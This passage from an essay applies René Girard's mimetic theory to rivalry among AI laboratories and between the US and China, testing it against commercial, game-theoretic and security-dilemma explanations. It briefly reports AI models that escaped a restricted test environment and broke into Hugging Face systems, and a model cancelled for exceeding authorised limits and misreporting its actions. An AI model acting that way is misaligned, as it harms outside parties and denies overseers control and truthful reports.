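Musk still feared DeepMind after OpenAI was founded. In February 2016 he wrote to OpenAI's leaders that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and told them to pay whatever it took to hire the best researchers. By 2017 the founders thought they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and compete for staff, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk wanted control, the others refused, and he left the board in 2018. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he and Altman had both tried to become chief executive.

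Two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, emailed Musk and Altman in September 2017 with objections to both. They reminded Musk that he had wanted to stop Hassabis from using AI to become a dictator, and said his own proposal could give him the same power. They told Altman they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, because the reasons he gave had changed.

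This email is some of the best early evidence for a Girardian reading. People who had joined forces to keep AI out of one man's control were now competing over which of them would control it. Two colleagues who knew them well could not see how Altman's wish for the title related to the organisation's purpose. But anyone who sincerely expected AI to transform the world would also care a great deal about controlling it, and might well trust himself more than anybody else without copying a rival.

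OpenAI published a charter in April 2018 (Willison, 2026). The charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

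A laboratory that meant to keep OpenAI's promise would have almost no enmity, in the Armstrong model's sense, towards a project of this kind, so it would have little reason to cut precautions to overtake it. Keeping the promise would also be strong evidence against a Girardian reading, because few things would be harder for a person absorbed in a rivalry than helping the rival win.

OpenAI's charter left it to OpenAI to judge whether another project shared its values and was ahead. The charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, because OpenAI believed that policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough. Two laboratories could hold these beliefs and still race each other in good conscience if each doubted that the other deserved its help.

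The promise survived OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, and the charter is still on the company's website. But OpenAI left the promise out of the new statement of principles it published in April 2026. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles*, takes this to mean that the company will no longer step aside. OpenAI has neither announced that it is withdrawing the promise nor publicly acted on it. In August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset*, Altman expected that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system it would call AGI. By OpenAI's own forecast, the two-year condition no longer looks remote.

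Girard's theory could explain why OpenAI's promise to stop competing under certain conditions faded as real rivals appeared, but so could money. By May 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had an obvious reason not to advertise those conditions.

### Anthropic leaves, and Google reacts

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI before he, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Several accounts trace the split to distrust of Sam Altman. One of them, *The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself*, summarizes an investigation by The New Yorker and reports that Amodei kept more than 200 pages of private documents about his time at OpenAI.

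A Girardian would notice that the Amodeis had worked beside Altman, learned to want the same thing, and then set out to build it with much the same methods, like a doctoral student who ends up competing with a supervisor. But engineers have left to start competing companies throughout Silicon Valley's history. Eight left William Shockley's laboratory in 1957 to found Fairchild Semiconductor, and two of them later founded Intel. People who know how to build something, and who no longer trust their employer to build it well, can decide to build it themselves without imitating a mediator. Anthropic also argued that it had to work with the most capable AI models to study how to make them safe, which is close to the argument in OpenAI's charter.

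Imitation poorly explains Anthropic's first big product decision. Anthropic says it trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up AI progress. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude the following March, when holding it back could no longer prevent a race to sell chatbots.

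Microsoft came to want advanced AI after watching a competitor. In June 2019, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, admitted in an email that he had at first been dismissive of competitors' work in AI, but had become "very, very worried" once he examined how far Microsoft was behind Google in training AI models. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI the next month. The email later became public in the US government's antitrust case against Google.

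Scott's email is the kind of before-and-after evidence needed to test Girard's theory, since he wanted the technology more after seeing that a rival had it. But he had also learned something about its value, because Google was already using language models to improve its products. Economists would call that learning from others. His worry about being behind also suggests competition, so the email can be explained without envy.

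Google, in turn, reacted to OpenAI. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017, and the company had announced a conversational AI model, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not opened it to the public. After ChatGPT's success, Google's managers declared a "code red", and in February 2023 the company announced its own chatbot, Bard. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who had just put OpenAI's technology into Microsoft's search engine, said of Google in an interview, "I want people to know that we made them dance." In April, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group.

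The order of events resembles Stendhal's story, in which the mayor's haste turns an imagined rival into a real one. OpenAI's founders wanted to stop Google from winning, and seven years later their product made Google move faster. But Google's reaction has a simple commercial explanation. Search advertising brought in more than half of its revenue, and people who got their answers from a chatbot might stop searching. Google would have had to respond even if it had no interest in OpenAI's prestige.

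### Altman's dismissal as a scapegoating

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026) recounts that Sutskever, the chief scientist, had sent secret memos to three other directors that autumn. For weeks they had privately discussed whether Altman and Brockman were fit to run the company. Sutskever had once considered both men friends and had officiated at Brockman's wedding in OpenAI's offices.

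During the crisis, a blogger who was interested in Girard but had some doubts about him suggested that Altman was a sacrificial victim. As head of OpenAI, Altman was a natural focus for other people's rivalries. The blogger did not develop the idea and admitted that nobody could know how the reading would turn out without working it through.

Most of the facts count against interpreting Altman's dismissal from OpenAI as scapegoating. Girard's scapegoat mechanism needs a group that unites against a victim, but more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless Altman came back. Sutskever, one of the directors who had dismissed him, signed their letter. Altman returned within five days, and two of the other directors who had dismissed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. The directors had also made specific accusations that Altman could dispute, whereas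 Girard's victims are guilty only in the eyes of the crowd.

One could keep the scapegoat interpretation by treating the directors as the victims, since nearly everyone united against them and their departure restored some calm. That fits the events better, but it means choosing the victim after the outcome is known. Either way, the theory would explain only a dispute over who should run one laboratory. The race between laboratories was involved mainly when the board approached Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Amodei declined, so the companies' rivalry did not end in a merger, as the one between PayPal and X.com had.

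### Musk against OpenAI

Musk registered xAI in March 2023. Later that month he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful AI models for six months. He may have wanted time to catch up, but he may also have been afraid of the technology, which he had been warning about for years.

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable purpose. In February 2025, with the case under way, he led a group of investors who offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI. Altman refused and publicly offered to buy Twitter, which Musk owned, for $9.74 billion. The exchange looks like a quarrel between Girard's doubles, in which each man copies the other's move. Musk's bid also had a practical use, because it could force OpenAI to put a higher price on the charity's assets in its planned restructuring.

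The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Michigan Public reports that Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million, told the court that Altman "stole a charity". OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had himself supported a for-profit arm and resented the company's success without him. They called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Altman testified that the founders had started OpenAI partly because they believed no one person should control AGI. According to AP, he said he had once thought very highly of Musk and found it extremely painful that someone he respected so much kept attacking the company in public.

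Altman's testimony fits Girard's account of a mediator who is first admired and then becomes an obstacle. But anyone might feel what he described after a friend and backer left and then sued. Altman also had an interest in presenting the case to the jury as a personal grudge.

Money explains less of Musk's side of the lawsuit than one might expect, because he asked for whatever OpenAI and Microsoft had to give up, which could have been as much as $150 billion, to go to OpenAI's charitable arm and not to him. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the for-profit company. At least three other motives are possible: a sincere belief that Altman and Brockman had broken a promise, a wish to weaken a competitor, and a wish to beat Altman. The first is harder to accept as the full explanation because Musk's own AI company, xAI, was also for-profit.

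Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that the jury found Musk knew of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021. He sued only after ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous and he had founded a competitor. A Girardian would say that OpenAI's success gave him the motive. Musk's lawyers explained the timing differently, saying that OpenAI abandoned its commitments after Microsoft's $10 billion deal in 2023.

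The trial did not settle which account is right. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed his claims. The jury stopped at the first question on its form and never considered whether OpenAI had broken a promise, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). PBS reported that Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal.

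The two companies had other quarrels. xAI had sued OpenAI, accusing it of stealing trade secrets through a former xAI engineer, but a federal judge dismissed the suit in June because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced him to take them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). In August OpenAI decided to stop supplying its AI models to the coding tool Cursor, which Musk's company SpaceX had bought. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* gave as one reason that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke OpenAI's terms of service. The admission concerned distillation, which means training one AI model on another's outputs.

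Distillation is literal imitation, but it copies a competitor's product rather than its desires. Companies do it because copying is cheaper than starting from nothing.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI clashed most openly over military work. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted to bar the Pentagon from using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose to strike targets without human oversight. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use AI for all lawful purposes and set a deadline of 27 February. Amodei refused on 26 February. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk.

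OpenAI agreed to its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Altman had supported Anthropic's position earlier that week, and he told his staff that the Pentagon would accept essentially the same limits from OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). The Pentagon had approached him at least two days before the deadline. The official Emil Michael said he had needed to find alternatives in a hurry and that Altman "was willing to jump" (Hvylya, drawing on The New Yorker's investigation).

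The episode fits the prisoner's dilemma better than it fits mimetic rivalry. Jonathan Iwry, a researcher at the Wharton School, complained to Fortune that the other companies could have stood with Anthropic against the Pentagon. Because they did not, Anthropic held out alone and lost the business to OpenAI, which made a deal. A Girardian could point out that Altman adopted Anthropic's principles and then took its customer in the same week. But a government contract is worth having no matter who held it before, and Michael was acting like any buyer who fears depending on one supplier.

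Anthropic benefited from holding out. Desmarais reports that some users boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Claude, and that by April Anthropic was valued at $800 billion, about the same as OpenAI. That month, OpenAI's revenue chief accused Anthropic of inflating its revenue projections, according to Fortune. Girard would expect hostility to rise as two rivals draw level. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to many of the same investors, so each had a financial reason to cast doubt on the other's figures.

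Some of the laboratories' growing resemblance had an outside cause. In April Anthropic gave its AI model Mythos, which had powerful hacking abilities, only to selected partners. OpenAI later released GPT-5.6 in the same limited way. Altman told his staff that the federal government had asked for the limited release, The Information reported, although it looks like one company copying the other. This is a clear example of the outside pressure that DiMaggio and Powell thought makes organisations alike.

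### When laboratories hold back

By the summer of 2026, people at rival laboratories were asking for a way to slow down together. In June Anthropic proposed a system for temporarily suspending the most advanced AI development worldwide, provided that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. OpenAI suggested an international body that could slow development if necessary, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026).

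In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if necessary (Fortune, 2026). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. An early version of the list, copied by akrolsmir (2026), had 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

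Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the laboratories as believing that none of them could slow down alone. Anthropic's condition makes sense on that view. Wagman (2026) reports that Christopher Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, spoke at the Vatican in May about incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. People who describe their incentives this clearly have not obviously lost their judgement to a rivalry, though they were still subject to those incentives.

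In August Anthropic published a 186-page report and said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards the report described. Four days later OpenAI said it was pausing some of its work because it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached the "critical" risk level in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public.

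A Girardian could compare OpenAI with Stendhal's mayor, who becomes a liberal once Valenod is the royalists' candidate, but OpenAI had reasons of its own. In July, AI models it was testing had escaped their restricted environment and broken into systems at another company, Hugging Face. Several of its senior safety staff had also left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause. Competition for staff, which had pushed OpenAI to grow in 2016, may have made it more careful ten years later.

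OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and later that month abandoned the October launch of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Internal tests had raised doubts about whether the new model would stay within authorised limits and report its own actions accurately, according to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026). Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) says OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

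This decision counts against the strongest version of the mimetic explanation, in which the rival matters more than the prize. OpenAI gave up an advantage over its competitors because of what it had learned about its own product. The sacrifice was limited, though, because customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra and two other new AI models. A product that exceeds its permissions and misreports what it has done could also drive customers away. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

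The technology writer Cory Doctorow (2026) is suspicious of AI companies' caution. *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* argues that customers can switch chatbots at almost no cost, so a company that has spent billions on a better model loses its advantage as soon as a competitor releases another, and has to spend again. The companies would be better off if they agreed to stop, but antitrust law forbids such a pact, and Chinese developers would catch up while it lasted. Doctorow suspects that talk of dangerous superintelligence could help the companies win the government's permission for a pact and its protection from China.

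Doctorow's explanation, like Thiel's point about airline profits, doesn't require competitors to copy each other's desires. It also explains why fierce competitors might sign the same statement. Doctorow thinks selling access to very expensive AI models may never be profitable, but his argument about switching doesn't depend on that.

A commercial motive explains a truce better than it explains one company holding back alone. If customers switch so easily, OpenAI could expect to lose some of them by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, and no competitor had promised to wait. The danger can also be real even if companies have a commercial motive for a truce, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened whether or not it helped anyone's lobbying.

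On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They also wrote that competition drives progress and helps to prevent a concentration of power, whereas OpenAI had mostly worried about competition in its 2018 charter. But the belief that the way to counter a powerful laboratory is to start another goes back to Altman's 2015 email, and it gives every new founder a reason to join the race.

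### Other readings through Girard

Altman has come close to a Girardian account himself. In April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his home, he wrote a blog post about the "Shakespearean drama" between AI companies, as Telecomlive's *Sam Altman reveals why there's 'so much Shakespearean drama' between AI companies* reports. Thiel had also turned to Shakespeare to explain why similar companies fight. But Altman took his explanation from Tolkien, comparing AGI to the ring of power, which makes people do crazy things. He concluded that the technology should be shared widely so that nobody has the ring.

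Tolkien's ring corrupts people by its own power, even when they have no rival for it. Girard would trace the craziness to the other people who want the ring. Altman's comparison of AGI to the ring therefore supports the idea that pursuing AGI distorts people's judgement, but not Girard's explanation of how.

Freund's *The age of the algorithmic society* (2024) applies Girard's theory to the people who use AI, so it doesn't explain why the laboratories compete to build it. In Freund's account, AI takes the place of the mediator. People learn what to want from algorithms' recommendations and find it harder to tell their own choices from manipulation. Freund expects AGI to strengthen this influence because it would understand human desires better.

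*The Mimetic Intelligence Trap*, a blog essay, applies Girard's theory to business and the nuclear arms race. It describes Apple and Microsoft, and later Meta and TikTok, as caught in imitating each other, and recommends that competitors pursue something different. A reader replied that two parties who arrive at the same good strategy aren't necessarily copying each other, and that the AI race is mostly about expected earnings.

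Similar strategies prove little about mimetic rivalry, but expected earnings do depend partly on rivals. Nobody has yet sold AGI, so investors have to guess what it will be worth, and they can see how much other companies are spending to build it. If they treat that spending as evidence of its value, they are copying one another, but this is herding rather than mimetic desire.

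## The United States and China, 2017 to 2026

The founders of the AI laboratories explained what they wanted in emails. No comparable record exists for a country, whose officials, generals and companies often want different things. Girard nevertheless extended his theory to states in *Battling to the End*, and one paragraph of the book is about China and the United States.

### Girard on China and America

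The South African philosopher Johann Rossouw (2026) quotes the paragraph in the original French in *Donald Trump, realisme en die eietydse geopolitiese mimetiese wedywering*. Girard writes that the coming struggle between the two countries is between two forms of capitalism that will grow more and more alike, and has nothing to do with a clash of civilisations. He thinks people want to see differences where none exist.

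Girard then makes an exception for the Chinese. He writes that their military culture has taught for three thousand years how to turn an opponent's strength against him, and that they feel little attraction to the Western example but imitate it to triumph over it. He adds that their policy may be all the more formidable because they understand imitation and have mastered it.

This exception fits badly with the rest of his theory. In Stendhal's novel, Rênal copies a desire from Valenod without knowing it. A government that knowingly imitates a rival to win has learned from the rival how to compete, but it may have wanted to win anyway. Girard's paragraph doesn't mention AI, and his claim about three thousand years of strategy is too sweeping to check.

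Girard extended his theory from persons to states by relying on Clausewitz, who described war as a duel on a larger scale. That comparison doesn't explain how rivalry between persons becomes rivalry between states. Rossouw's explanation is the leaders themselves. Drawing on the historian Andrew Liu, he traces Trump's tariffs to the 1980s, when Japan sold far more to the United States than it bought, and Trump formed a view of Japan that he later transferred to China. Xi admired America at first and helped companies such as FedEx and McDonald's set up in China, but he also saw Japan's economy suffer after its government gave in to American pressure to export less. Rossouw calls the two men symmetrical rivals, but they drew opposite lessons from Japan, independently of each other.

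Rossouw also draws on Girard's distinction between patriotism, which doesn't depend on rivalry with other countries, and chauvinism, a hatred that conceals admiration for a rival. Rossouw equates chauvinism with what the political scientist John Mearsheimer calls hypernationalism, the belief that another nation is inferior and dangerous. But Girard and Mearsheimer disagree about its cause. Mearsheimer thinks competition for security makes nations hate each other, so hatred should rise and fall with the military threat. On Girard's account, hatred should grow as the countries become more alike, even if the threat stays the same.

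The United States and China seem to be growing more alike. Mitter (2025) writes that the contrast between a liberal American project and an authoritarian Chinese one is no longer obvious. *More American than America* (2018), an article in a journal of Girardian studies, argues that the two countries now imitate each other while Americans insist on the difference. Governments can copy techniques, policies or desires, but Girard's subject is only the copying of desires. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz explained the copying of techniques and policies without envy. He argued that competition makes states similar because those that ignore their rivals' successful practices put themselves at a disadvantage. An essay by Mark Leonard in The Strategist gives an example of copied policy. Obama sought a Pacific trade bloc, Xi responded with the Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of investment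 abroad, and Trump responded to that with his own Indo-Pacific initiative.

### AlphaGo and the 2017 plan

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that originated in China. It beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017. That July, China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Two professors who had advised the government told The New York Times that AlphaGo's victory over Lee had been a kind of Sputnik moment, a reference to the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957.

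If they were right, Chinese officials wanted AI more after AlphaGo showed that a foreign company had it, but the officials had already wanted it before then. Robin Li, who runs the search company Baidu, had proposed a national "China Brain" project in March 2015, and the State Council had made AI a priority of its internet policy that July. Jeffrey Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, read the 2017 plan as part of a longer series of Chinese technology plans. Its drafters could also consult two AI reports the Obama White House had published in October 2016, but borrowing from those would be copying a policy rather than a desire.

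AlphaGo also showed what the technology could do, which was a reason to want it regardless of who had built it. A desire copied from a rival would depend on who the builder was. To identify such a desire, a historian would need evidence that the same victory by a Chinese program would have impressed Chinese officials less. Even then, the difference could have another explanation, because a Chinese victory would also have changed their sense of danger.

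### Talk of a race

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, researchers at Cambridge, warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talking about a race could be dangerous even if there wasn't one. Such talk could discourage cooperation and help start a real race, in which competitors would neglect safety.

Game theory can explain how this might happen. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma in which hurrying alone scores 2.5, a player should be careful only if the other is more than two-thirds likely to be careful. Suppose an American official is 80 per cent confident of Chinese restraint. Being careful is then worth 2.4 on average, and hurrying is worth 2.2. If speeches about a race lower that confidence to 60 per cent, being careful is worth 1.8 and hurrying 1.9. The official then hurries, although nobody in China has done anything new, and this gives Chinese officials real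 evidence of American haste.

Old Sorel's lie about a better offer also created a contest through words alone, but according to Girard it worked by making the mayor want the tutor more. The official in the example values AI exactly as before and is only more afraid, and reliable news that the Chinese were holding back would end that fear.

Events in 2026 suggest that race talk affects policy. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, recounts that the White House was due to issue an order in May inviting developers to submit advanced AI models for voluntary government review. Trump postponed it, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and he didn't want to get in the way of that. He signed a weaker version on 2 June. Ferguson also mentions a political fund backed by OpenAI's Greg Brockman that had raised more than $125 million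 in a year and argued that AI rules would help China overtake America. People who profit from light regulation have a reason to talk about a race whether or not they believe in it. Such talk also makes calls for restraint sound disloyal, as in Thiel's remark that the pope helps China.

A race also requires competitors who want the same thing. According to Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*, the Trump administration's action plan of July 2025 treated AI as a contest with a single finish line and a single victor. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of a Chinese government race to superintelligence. A State Council plan of August 2025 supports him, since its main targets were for adoption. Smart devices and AI agents were to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The evidence is less clear for Chinese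 companies, because both DeepSeek and Alibaba have said that they are trying to build AGI.

Different aims are a problem for a mimetic explanation, because a government that wants AI in its factories could leave superintelligence to others. Girard's theory would gain support if Chinese leaders adopted superintelligence as a goal because American leaders had done so, without learning anything new about its uses or dangers. Nobody has yet shown that this has happened.

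### Chips and the security dilemma

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough, and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible. The next month, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them.

Mearsheimer's theory explains the desire for the largest possible lead by the security dilemma, though that desire may sound like wanting to beat a rival for its own sake. The steps a state takes to make itself safer usually make other states less safe. Governments can count each other's weapons but cannot be sure of each other's intentions, so they prepare for the worst. In an example Rossouw takes from Mearsheimer, the United States sent aircraft carriers towards the Taiwan Strait in 1996. Its leaders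 sincerely considered the move defensive, but the Chinese saw it as encirclement. A retired Chinese admiral later compared the US Navy to a man with a criminal record loitering outside a family's gate.

Rossouw thinks the security dilemma is closely related to Girard's escalation to extremes. They predict much of the same behaviour, including each side's belief that the other started the rivalry. But two governments in a security dilemma would each be relieved to learn that the other had no hostile plans. Learning more about each other would not help Girard's doubles, because each wants what the other wants.

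The chip controls fit the security dilemma well. An American official can see them as a way to keep weapons from a possible enemy, while a Chinese official can see them as an attempt to keep China weak. In October 2025 China announced rules requiring foreign companies to get a licence for some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths, metals that chip and weapons makers need. The United States had already claimed similar control over foreign goods made with its technology. China suspended the rules a month later, after Trump and Xi reached a trade truce.

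*The West vs. the rest?* (Pang, 2023), an article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, also draws on Girard. It argues that Western leaders treat China as a mimetic rival and project their own history onto it, while Chinese diplomats refuse to answer in kind. That last claim is hard to reconcile with the copied policy, since Chinese officials did answer in kind in 2025.

Girard also claimed that an object becomes more valuable the harder it is to get, as quoted in Donnadieu's *Violence mimétique et géopolitique d’après une lecture systémique de René Girard* (2015). Banned chips should then be more attractive than permitted ones. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best AI chips they could buy with a licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,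 Bessent says* (2026). This is consistent with Girard's claim, but Bessent's own explanation was that China was trying to build its own chips, and after four years of changing American rules its buyers had good reason not to depend on a supplier that might be cut off again.

### DeepSeek and the dispute over copying

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that reasoned almost as well as OpenAI's best public model. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for R1's base model cost under $6 million. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Trump called R1 a wake-up call, and the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment, a comparison people had already made about an American advance and its effect on China.

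American leaders already wanted advanced AI, so they cannot have acquired the desire from R1. They did learn from its release that their lead was smaller than they had thought and that chip controls had not preserved it. The fall in Nvidia's share price is hard to explain by mimetic desire, because a rival's success with Nvidia's chips should then have made investors value them more. Investors instead feared that AI would need fewer chips. American developers did copy, or at least later adopt, DeepSeek's policy of releasing model weights. In August 2025, OpenAI released its first language models with downloadable weights since 2019, after Altman had said that the company had been on the wrong side of history about openness.

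In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, meaning that it had trained on their outputs. According to the Internet Governance Project (2026), executives of OpenAI and Anthropic privately warned officials in Washington in the summer of 2026 that Chinese companies were using distillation to close the gap. Distillation is a standard technique, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products.

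The warnings came amid talk of banning open-source AI models. On 24 July Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, published an open letter urging the government not to restrict models with downloadable weights. More than 100 companies signed it, including Google and Microsoft, but Anthropic did not. American companies were therefore divided over how to answer Chinese competition. Nvidia also had its own reason to oppose a ban, because people who download models need chips to run them.

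Distillation resembles Girard's description of the Chinese turning an opponent's strength against him, but it does not show what the copier wants. A company could distil an American AI model to sell a cheap coding assistant or to reach superintelligence first. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the real gap between China and America was between imitation and originality, and that China could not remain a follower for ever. His wish to stop copying could come from rivalry or from a desire to do original work, which many engineers share.

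Distillation should also make the race less attractive to the leader, because a lead is worth less if a follower can copy most of an advance within months. American officials have tried to protect the lead instead. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut everyone out of both models until the government lifted the ban at the end of the month.

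The Internet Governance Project finds it incoherent that Anthropic wants an international slowdown, which would need China's help, while urging Washington to deny China chips. The two aims conflict in practice, because export controls make Chinese officials less willing to trust American proposals, but a government can pursue both. The United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War and still signed arms control treaties with it.

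### Trump and Xi in autumn 2026

Xi visited Washington in late September 2026. He said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). The two leaders agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on communication during military crises, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

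ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical accounts of the dialogue. In these accounts, the US government calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese government calls it the AI Dialogue, although the White House had said that both leaders agreed to use Trump's term. The difference shows that Chinese officials could decline to copy Trump's vocabulary, but it isn't evidence that the two governments have different goals, because Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general.

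The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that no major operation should begin without a person involved. Neither side has explained how this agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Biden and Xi had made a narrower but clearer commitment when they met in Lima in November 2024. Both governments' accounts of that meeting said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

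The security dilemma explains this pattern well. Neither country gives up its lead by opening a channel for reporting accidents, and no leader wants to lose control of his own weapons. A country could gain much more by cheating on limits to how fast it develops AI, and neither government can yet inspect the other's AI projects well enough to catch cheating. The theory therefore predicts that frightened governments will agree to report accidents, keep their military promises vague and go on competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again, extending them to Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. Bessent said that the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese AI models.

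The strongest mimetic explanation fits these talks less well. If beating the rival mattered more than anything else, neither leader would have accepted an arrangement that also made the other safer. Girard's own position is harder to test. He held that the reciprocal action between enemies can postpone escalation as well as cause it, so either a successful summit or a failed one would be consistent with his view. Donnadieu is more definite, arguing that imitation leads to cooperation when the partners can share the object and can get it only by working together, and to rivalry when they can't share it. This correctly implies that the two countries would agree about accidents but not about who leads, which game theorists would also have predicted.

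Verification would better distinguish fear from mimetic rivalry. If inspectors could show each government that the other was holding back, a government driven by fear would have less reason to hurry, but one that wanted the lead because its rival did would still want it. Bessent thought China was probably many years behind in chips, yet his government was still tightening the controls, which points towards rivalry. But fear could also explain the tightening, since officials may believe that the controls are what keeps China behind, and Bessent also mentioned cyberattacks made with Chinese AI models.

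Ferguson wants the two governments to negotiate AI arms control, as the Americans and Soviets did for nuclear weapons after the Cuban missile crisis. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December and still have tariffs to settle. They could also explain there how the agreement on military AI will work, though inspectors would find it much harder to verify who gave an order than to count missiles.

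## Thiel's case against global AI governance, 2023 to 2026

Inspectors would need a great deal of power to prove that nobody was secretly building dangerous AI, and Peter Thiel has argued since 2023 that this power could be worse than the AI. He presents the argument as a warning about the Antichrist, a false saviour who, in one Christian tradition, rules the whole world shortly before it ends. Most of the argument, however, can be assessed without reference to religion.

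### From Oxford to Aspen

Thiel gave an early version of this argument in 2023 at the Oxford Union, a debating society. WORLD's *A remarkable word of warning* reports that he said technology was stagnant almost everywhere except in computing, and that fear of dangers such as climate change and AI had made the stagnation look desirable. He presented the philosopher Nick Bostrom as an advocate of aggressively policed world government, and concluded that people should fear the Antichrist more and the apocalypse less.

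In February 2024, Thiel told the economist Tyler Cowen, on the podcast Conversations with Tyler, that any list of threats to human survival should include "a one-world totalitarian government". He gave his fullest account that October, in a two-part interview with the Hoover Institution. He began with two novels of the early 1900s, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, in which the Antichrist takes over the world by giving hypnotic speeches. Thiel considers this a plot hole in both books. He thinks that since the atomic bomb appeared in 1945, a would-be ruler of the world could win power by talking constantly about the world's destruction and offering to prevent it.

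Thiel doesn't deny the dangers. In the first part of the Hoover Institution interview *Apocalypse Now*, he follows Girard in reading biblical prophecies of the end as a forecast of what people will do to each other with ever stronger weapons. He even said of Silicon Valley's debate about AI that "the effective altruists are winning the argument". Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them work on the risks of AI.

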